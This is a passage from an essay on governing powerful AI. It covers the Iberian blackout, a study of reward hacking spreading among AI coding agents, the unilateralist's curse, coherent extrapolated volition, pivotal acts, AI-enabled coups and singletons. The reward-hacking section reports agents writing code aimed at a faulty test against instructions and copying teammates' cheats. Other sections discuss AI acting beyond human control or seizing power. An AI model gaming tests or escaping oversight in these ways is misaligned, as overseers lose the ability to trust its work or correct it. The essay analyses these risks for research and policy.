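Red Eléctrica, Spain's grid operator, assessed the solar and wind plants as compliant, but it had an interest in that finding because it decided which conventional plants had to run. EPRI, an American research institute for the electricity industry, notes that fewer large generators able to control voltage were running that day than at any time in recent years. Not all of those that were running helped. Grid Strategies' *A review of reports on Spanish blackout causes and solutions* quotes the Spanish government's finding that some thermal plants absorbed less reactive power than expected and some even produced it.

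Better compliance might therefore have prevented the blackout, but several of the rules were inadequate. A power station had to meet its target only 75% of the time, so it could miss the target throughout a two-minute emergency and still comply. The rules also didn't say how fast it had to respond. Spain allowed voltages of up to 435 kV on its 400 kV grid, at least occasionally, whereas Portugal's limit was 420 kV. The higher limit was close to the voltage at which plants started to disconnect, so a grid could be seconds from collapse while still within its official limits.

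In contract terms, the operators assumed that power plants would hold the voltage down, but the solar and wind plants had never guaranteed it. A correct proof that every such plant kept its fixed ratio wouldn't have helped. After the blackout, Red Eléctrica (2025) recommended that all generators adjust their reactive power continuously and that the rules require them to deliver what they promise, which would supply the missing guarantee.

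Engineers could have described the failure mathematically. *The Iberian Blackout* (2025) reproduces it on a standard test grid as a voltage-control problem. But it's much easier to choose the right model after an accident. Much of the early debate was about inertia, the energy stored in heavy spinning generators, which slows changes in frequency. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) quotes the panel's conclusion that even much more inertia wouldn't have kept the grid synchronised. A certificate about frequency would have covered the wrong quantity until it was too late.

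### Cheating that spreads between AI agents

Generators affect one another through physical quantities that engineers can measure. AI agents that read one another's work can also copy one another's behaviour. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this copying in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems with one faulty test. Correct code failed the test, so agents could pass it only by writing code aimed at the test itself, which the instructions prohibited.

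When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could see a record of their teammates' submissions. When the record showed that a teammate's cheat had passed, 94% of the agents who saw it also cheated, compared with 4% when the record held only honest work. The models and their instructions against cheating were the same in both cases.

Catching cheats didn't stop them from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents still cheated after seeing a cheat in the record, where it was nearly always marked as rejected. Vaid suggests that a visible cheat shows other agents how to cheat, as well as seeming to permit it. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

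Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and all the tasks were programming problems. The results varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but only 12 cheated after one warning and 2 after two warnings. In the networks, every agent followed the rules on the next problem.

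A certificate for a narrow controller wouldn't have this weakness, because a controller whose only inputs are four measurements can't copy another agent's work. The problem matters more for the AI agents that would write the certificates. Proof checking would keep false theorems from spreading through Ammann's planned shared database, but not convenient modelling assumptions. If one agent made a proof easier by assuming that electricity demand never jumps, and reviewers accepted the assumption, other agents might use it in their own models. Testing each agent alone wouldn't show how often this happens.

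### Interactions, shared errors and harms that nobody owns

Certified systems can fail together when no contract covers how they interact. Suppose one certified system sets electricity prices and another schedules a fleet of 10,000 electric delivery lorries. When the price falls, all the lorries start charging. At 150 kW each, they draw 1.5 GW, about as much as a large power station produces. The price jumps, the lorries stop charging, the price falls, and the cycle repeats. The lorries' certificate covers deliveries and the price-setter's covers its market, but neither covers the interaction. A contract can fix this, for instance by requiring the fleet to stagger the start of charging over 15 minutes, but engineers can write it only if they know the two systems are connected.

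Contracts also fail when several systems rely on the same mistaken world model. Suppose a controller and its backup each have a 1% chance of a serious modelling error. If the errors are independent, both systems are wrong in one case in 10,000. If they use the same model, both are wrong in one case in 100, and the backup adds no protection against that error. Checking the contracts wouldn't reveal the mistake, because engineers would use the same model to check them. Digital Substation reports that before the Iberian blackout, the grid counted as secure against the loss of any single component. Neither the operators' standard check nor the automatic power cuts covered a rapid rise in voltage.

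ARIA's shared tools could make this problem better or worse. If teams in every domain describe the grid in the same language, engineers can see whether two contracts fit together. But if the teams also reuse the same description of the grid, an error in it will affect every domain. Two teams that model the same connection separately might notice that they disagree, though this takes more work. Monitoring the systems while they run can also catch some errors that every team has made.

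Finally, no single domain may be responsible for a harm, because Dalrymple's test compares each AI's actions with doing nothing, one AI at a time. Suppose two certified systems each overload the only power line to a town, and either overload alone would cause a blackout. If the first system had done nothing, the second would still have caused the blackout, so by this test the first did no harm. The same is true of the second, so both systems meet their specifications despite the blackout. A regulator could instead compare the real world with one in which both systems are switched off, but the proof would then need a model of both systems' domains, and for a thousand systems it would need a model of a thousand domains.

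Slow changes are even harder to assign. Institutions depend on the people who work for them, which gives those people some influence. If certified systems replaced staff in one field after another, the public could lose much of that influence without any system violating its specification. Ammann asks whether institutions can absorb this technology without losing the channels that keep them broadly aligned with people's interests, a question a grid operator can't answer by improving its controller.

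### Whether a single sovereign AI avoids these problems

A sovereign AI that ran both regions of the grid could calculate the eigenvalue for the pair and weaken the links itself. It could stagger the lorries' charging without negotiating with a delivery company. No harm would fall outside its responsibilities. The domain-by-domain plan can match this advantage of the build-first plan only if some authority examines the connections between domains.

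But the sovereign would still have parts. To manage grids, hospitals and factories at once, it would probably run many copies of itself alongside simpler controllers, and these would affect one another. Vaid's experiments show that the same model can behave very differently alone and in a group. So a proof about one copy of the sovereign in isolation wouldn't be enough. The copies wouldn't necessarily go wrong, since Vaid's models had no proof that they would keep their goals, but the builders would have to prove something about all the copies together, including what each may learn from the others. The AI would then need contracts between its own parts, and after launch it would write and check them without outside supervision.

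Shared errors could be worse among copies of one AI, which would probably start from the same world model and therefore the same mistakes. Separate grid and telephone companies may at least notice that their models disagree. A superintelligence might be much better at finding the shared mistakes than any group of companies, but its builders would have to rely on that ability before launching it.

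Making one AI responsible for preventing all harms also helps only if its goals cover all of them. If the builders forgot that people value having some influence over their institutions, the sovereign might remove that influence everywhere at once and still meet the goals it was given.

With separate systems, people can disconnect one, change a contract and try again. Spain had power back in 16 hours, and the panel could then recommend better rules for voltage control, protective equipment and emergency plans. This method works only if the failure is survivable and somebody has the authority to make companies in different fields, and sometimes different countries, accept the new contracts.

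## Who has the right to decide

Making companies in several countries accept new contracts takes authority, and launching a sovereign AI that acts for everyone on Earth takes much more. Critics of the build-first plan doubt that a small team could have that authority. The team may be wrong about its AI, nobody has given it permission, and its rivals may do something dangerous when they learn what it intends. A perfect proof would remove the danger of error, but the team would still lack a mandate. A worldwide vote would provide one, though it wouldn't make the AI any safer or stop a rival that ignored the result.

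### Why the most optimistic team acts first

Suppose five groups could each launch a sovereign AI, and all are considering the same unsafe design. Each group studies it independently and has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all five judge it correctly is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the chance that at least one launches is 41%. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives the general formula for this chance, 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, where N is the number of groups and p is each group's probability of making the mistake.

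The groups in this example all want what is best for humanity, and they underestimate the design as often as they overestimate it. But the group with the highest opinion of the design decides for everyone. Similarly, the winner of an auction has often paid too much. As Armstrong (2016) points out in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, everybody else there thought the item was worth less. Bostrom and colleagues give the historical example of Thomas Austin, a grazier who brought a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done the same. Austin thought a few rabbits would do little harm, but they became one of the country's worst pests.

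The 41% figure depends on the groups making their mistakes independently. If they all rely on the same flawed world model, they will tend to be wrong together, and the chance of a launch could be as low as 10%. A proof checker removes some mistakes entirely, but each group still has to judge whether the specification describes a good future.

Supporters of building first can use the unilateralist's curse to argue for hurrying. If one careful team can launch today and ten groups will be able to in a few years, waiting raises the chance of a mistaken launch from 10% to 65%, assuming each group has an independent 10% chance of launching by mistake.

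Bostrom and colleagues recommend a "principle of conformity", under which each group becomes reluctant enough to act alone that the curse disappears. For example, the members of a group can ask how good the design would probably be if every other group rated it lower than they did. Voting also works, since requiring at least three of the five groups to agree cuts the chance of a mistaken launch from 41% to under 1%. The groups could also share their evidence, but Bostrom and colleagues note that sharing it may be dangerous. A team that published its whole design for others to check might also show them how to build a rival.

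*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends acting alone and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support their principle. That is a fair objection to applying the principle everywhere. But people survived the mistakes in the historical record and could undo some of them, so a rule that is too cautious for publishing a scientific discovery may still be right for launching an AI that nobody can switch off.

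### Consent that nobody asked for

In 2004, Yudkowsky proposed that the AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster, partly because he wanted to avoid "hijacking the destiny of humankind". He called this goal coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, and the AI would act only where people's wishes agreed. In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. His "volition" is therefore box B, even though he decided on box A. CEV would apply the same reasoning to moral and political questions, for everyone alive.

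The design limits the programmers' influence in several ways. The AI needs more agreement to make something happen than to prevent it. A strong, clear wish held by 10% of people can outweigh a faint, confused preference held by 60%. The AI replaces itself if people's extrapolated wishes favour a different design, and shuts down if they favour having no such AI.

Yudkowsky asked what he would advise al-Qaeda programmers to do if they were building a superintelligence and sincerely wanted not to ruin the future. He would tell them to include everyone's wishes, not just those of Muslims, so he thought he should follow the same advice.

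CEV is a good answer to the fear that programmers will favour themselves, but a weaker one to the complaint that nobody else was consulted. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in 1973 that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. Doctors operate on unconscious patients on the assumption that they would agree, but only because those patients can't be asked, whereas most of humanity can be asked.

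Yudkowsky accepted much of this for ordinary life. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, others should accept his answer, and nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests. He thought an AI needed different precautions, since people are bad at extrapolating one another's wishes and too fond of interfering. But people would decide whether to launch the AI. If they launched it against the wishes of a public that had heard their case, they would be doing what he said the politician shouldn't do. He recognized part of this difficulty when he wrote that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision."

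The best defence of launching without prior approval is that holding back also imposes an outcome on people. If a careless developer is about to launch an unsafe AI, the lives of billions of people who never agreed to that will depend on the result. This is a strong argument in a real emergency, but the team itself would be judging whether there was one, and the most alarmed of several teams would act first, just as the most optimistic one would. Approval after the launch wouldn't justify it either, because by then the AI could influence what people knew and believed.

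Somebody also has to choose whose wishes count. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account from a site that explained AI alignment, includes everyone alive, even small children and tribes that have never heard of AI. It leaves out animals and the dead, partly because neither can object or withdraw political support. If enough living people care about animals, those people's extrapolated wishes should protect the animals. A commenter on the site doubts that giving everyone equal weight would prevent conflict, because it would greatly reduce the influence of researchers, investors and regulators, who may be best able to fight the project.

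The rule for combining wishes can matter even more. Under one proposal, people's extrapolated selves bargain, and if they can't agree, a lottery makes one person dictator. Suppose 1% of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else that is 100 times as bad as a heaven would be good. Their 1% chance of winning cancels out the 99% chance of heaven, so the others would give up almost everything to avoid the lottery. In a 2023 note, Yudkowsky agreed that this rules out the proposal. He added that anyone who couldn't reliably spot such a flaw, possibly including himself, wasn't smart enough to implement CEV.

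Arbital doesn't recommend CEV for a first AI. The first AI should carry out a limited pivotal act, and the team might agree in advance to use CEV for the second. That makes technical sense, but it means CEV doesn't answer the charge of usurpation when the team forcibly stops everyone else.

A team could check the AI's conclusions before letting it act. In 2004 Yudkowsky considered a "Last Judge", a tolerant person who would look at the predicted future and answer only yes or no. Another proposal, described on Arbital, is to give the extrapolated wishes of the project's contributors a veto over the result, weighted by how much each contributed. Both checks could catch a disaster, but they give a few people power over everyone else. In an example on Arbital, ancient Greeks inspect the future their AI has chosen and reject it because it contains no glorious deaths in battle.

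### What the plan does to rivals

In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), Critch argued that intending to shut down every other project by force does harm even if nobody carries out the plan. Staff change jobs and talk, and rivals who hear that a company plans to destroy their hardware will fear for their property, and perhaps for their lives, and will take more risks to finish first. The company also has to hire people who can tolerate such a plan. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he added that its chief executive would have to wonder whether one of these employees might walk out with the AI on a thumb drive and use it for their own idea of the greater good.

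A pseudonymous forum post, *Claim*, uses a small game to make the worry about racing more precise. Two equally capable developers each decide whether to race. A race may end in catastrophe, worth −1 to both. Otherwise it produces a friendly AI, which is worth more to its builder than to the other developer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each project has a 20% chance of causing catastrophe and a friendly AI is worth 1 to its builder and 0.8 to the other developer.

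| What the first friendly AI does | Risk if both race | Value of joining a rival's race | Value of holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops all other projects at once | 20% | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| Leaves other projects alone | 36% | 0.22 | 0.44 |

If the winner stops everyone else, only one project is ever completed, so a second racer adds no risk and has good reason to join. If the winner leaves the others alone, a second racer adds its own 20% risk and does better by holding back. A believable plan to stop everyone else can therefore start a race that wouldn't otherwise happen. But if both developers are going to race anyway, the table supports stopping the loser, because that cuts the risk from 36% to 20%.

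Critch thought humanity should have emergency ways to disable the hardware a rogue AI runs on, but that AI companies shouldn't be the ones planning to use them. A company that develops an alarming new capability can demonstrate it to influential outsiders who had thought it impossible, and those outsiders can then help regulate AI.

The most common reply was that outsiders wouldn't listen. One commenter said that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan. In a longer reply, a commenter distinguished acts that are unlikely to cause a disaster from acts that are unlikely to be followed by one. American regulators blocked Covid tests early in the pandemic, which prevented harm from bad tests but allowed much more harm from the virus. Similarly, a careful AI project that waits for many partners may do no damage itself but lose to a careless project.

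Events partly support Critch. In 2026 the American government restricted frontier models after seeing what they could do, though its criteria are still secret. The argument about delay also applies only to a careful team that is close to winning.

### Seizing power with AI

People who seize power have always needed soldiers and officials, any of whom could refuse to help. An obedient AI that did those jobs would remove this check, even if it had no bad goals of its own. The head of a company or a government could secretly train a military AI to be loyal to one person, and it might pass that loyalty on to the successors it helps to build. A coup could also make it easier for an AI to take over, because plotters who can't rely on people have to trust the AI with weapons and secrets.

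Until people know the AI's goals, a successful build-first launch would look much like a coup. If the team published its specification and proof certificate, outsiders could check that the AI was designed to serve humanity and not the team, as long as they could confirm that the AI actually running was the one described. But publishing them would warn rivals that a launch was coming.

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) asks how to make a single project run by the US government safer, without taking a position on whether there should be one. One proposal is for Congress to give a board of technical experts the legal power to block the training of a new model. Under others, junior staff could trigger an emergency pause, and anyone who disagreed with a decision could have a representative argue their case anonymously. The project would also prepare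 for an attempt by insiders to seize power.

These measures address error and make a coup harder. They do less for legitimacy outside the United States, since about 96% of humanity has no vote for Congress. They also don't settle how rivals would react. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a plan for using a decisive lead without violence that leaves other countries their sovereignty and gives them no cause to retaliate, but admits that this "may prove impossible". In that case the project should turn to diplomacy. A project that launched a sovereign AI would find such a plan even harder to devise, because the AI would be meant to overrule other countries' decisions about their own AI.

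### Who sets the acceptable risk

The domain-by-domain plan has no single launch, but people still have to choose the limits in every specification. Mathematics cannot determine whether one in 10,000 is an acceptable probability of harm. The collective deliberation that Dalrymple and colleagues favour is hard to organise for thousands of systems.

Existing regulators show a more practical way to set limits on risk. Since 1988 Britain's Health and Safety Executive has treated a one in 10,000 yearly risk of death as the most an industry should normally impose on any member of the public. Officials chose that number, but they published it after a public inquiry into a nuclear power station recommended doing so. Parliament can overrule them, and they can tighten a limit that proves too loose.

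The British limit caps the risk to each individual, whereas Dalrymple's sample specification caps the chance that anybody is harmed. Neither number measures how the risk is shared. A controller might meet its limit while always cutting off the same village in an emergency. The villagers could reasonably object even if the total risk was tiny, and somebody would have to decide whether their objection counts.

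Dalrymple's 2022 design would have stakeholders bargain over such questions. A policy passes its test if no change could make one stakeholder better off without making another worse off. This rules out waste but allows unfair outcomes. If two people are dividing £100, giving all of it to one of them passes the test, because the second person can gain only if the first loses.

A common way to choose among such policies is to split the gains from agreement equally. Suppose a grid company and a village can share £100 of benefits if they agree, but without an agreement the company gets £60 and the village gets nothing. Agreement adds £40, so the company ends up with £80 and the village with £20. The village is represented and the rule treats both sides alike, but the company still gets four times as much because it would do better than the village if they didn't agree. As in the dictator lottery,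 the outcome depends largely on what each side would get without an agreement.

In principle, CEV includes everyone, which no committee could. A panel on a British grid controller might include the operator, the regulator and a patients' group, but nobody from the neighbouring countries that trade power with Britain. However, panel members can give real consent because they can argue, refuse and resign, whereas people take part in CEV only as an AI's predictions of them, so their consent is hypothetical.

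Giving every stakeholder a veto would create the opposite of the unilateralist's curse. If a system is safe but each of five stakeholders has a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting it, the chance that at least one blocks it is again 41%. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any one of five countries can stop a resolution. Blocking a certificate can leave an older and more dangerous system running, even though it may seem the cautious choice. Majority voting would reduce the chance of a wrong rejection to below 1%, but the minority would have to live with a risk it had voted against.

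### Whether the enforcers would be a singleton

The domain-by-domain plan would give the most power to whatever body stops unverified AI worldwide. When Critch suggested a network of devices that could disable rogue AI, Yudkowsky asked whether the "world global dictatorship" that would run it was sure to stay friendly to its citizens.

Bostrom requires a singleton to have the power to prevent threats to its supremacy and to control such things as taxes and territory. A treaty that countries can leave has neither power. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, lets members withdraw on three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. The world survived North Korea's withdrawal and test, but it might not survive one country leaving an AI treaty and building an unsafe superintelligence.

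So a body that could reliably stop unverified AI everywhere would have to be able to overrule even the United States and China. It would then have most of the first of Bostrom's powers, the ability to prevent threats to its own supremacy, since a rival superintelligence or a great power's refusal to comply would be among the main threats. It would have no formal say over taxes or borders. But if AI came to run much of the economy and the armed forces, deciding which AIs could operate would give the body a lot of influence over everything else.

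| | Can it prevent threats to its supremacy? | Does it control taxes, territory and so on? | Is it a singleton? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A treaty that countries can leave | No | No | No |
| A body that can overrule any country on AI | Mostly | Not formally | Nearly |
| A sovereign AI after a successful build-first launch | Yes | It could | Yes |

Bostrom's main worry about singletons applies to institutions as well as machines. People in a badly governed country can emigrate or copy their neighbours, and more successful countries can overtake it. None of this is possible under a bad singleton because it has no neighbours, and with good enough surveillance it might last forever.

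Supporters of a treaty can answer that countries would create this body by agreement and could limit it to large training runs, divide its powers and give it an expiry date. Bostrom thinks a singleton can be democratic, and that creating one early could prevent a single country or elite from seizing a decisive advantage. These are advantages over a private launch, but the consent would be incomplete. Many governments would sign on behalf of citizens who can't vote, and a coalition led by the United States and China would have to enforce the limits in countries that had never signed. The body would also have an interest in deciding that the emergency wasn't over.

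Supporters of building one proven-safe AI first can reply that if someone must be able to stop everyone, an AI with proven goals is safer than officials whom power may corrupt. That would be a good argument if the proof existed and people agreed on the goals. Until then, officials have the advantage of depending on inspectors, judges and soldiers who can refuse an order. An enforcement body that replaced those people with certified AI would lose this safeguard, and the certificates would protect the public only if someone outside the body had written the specifications.
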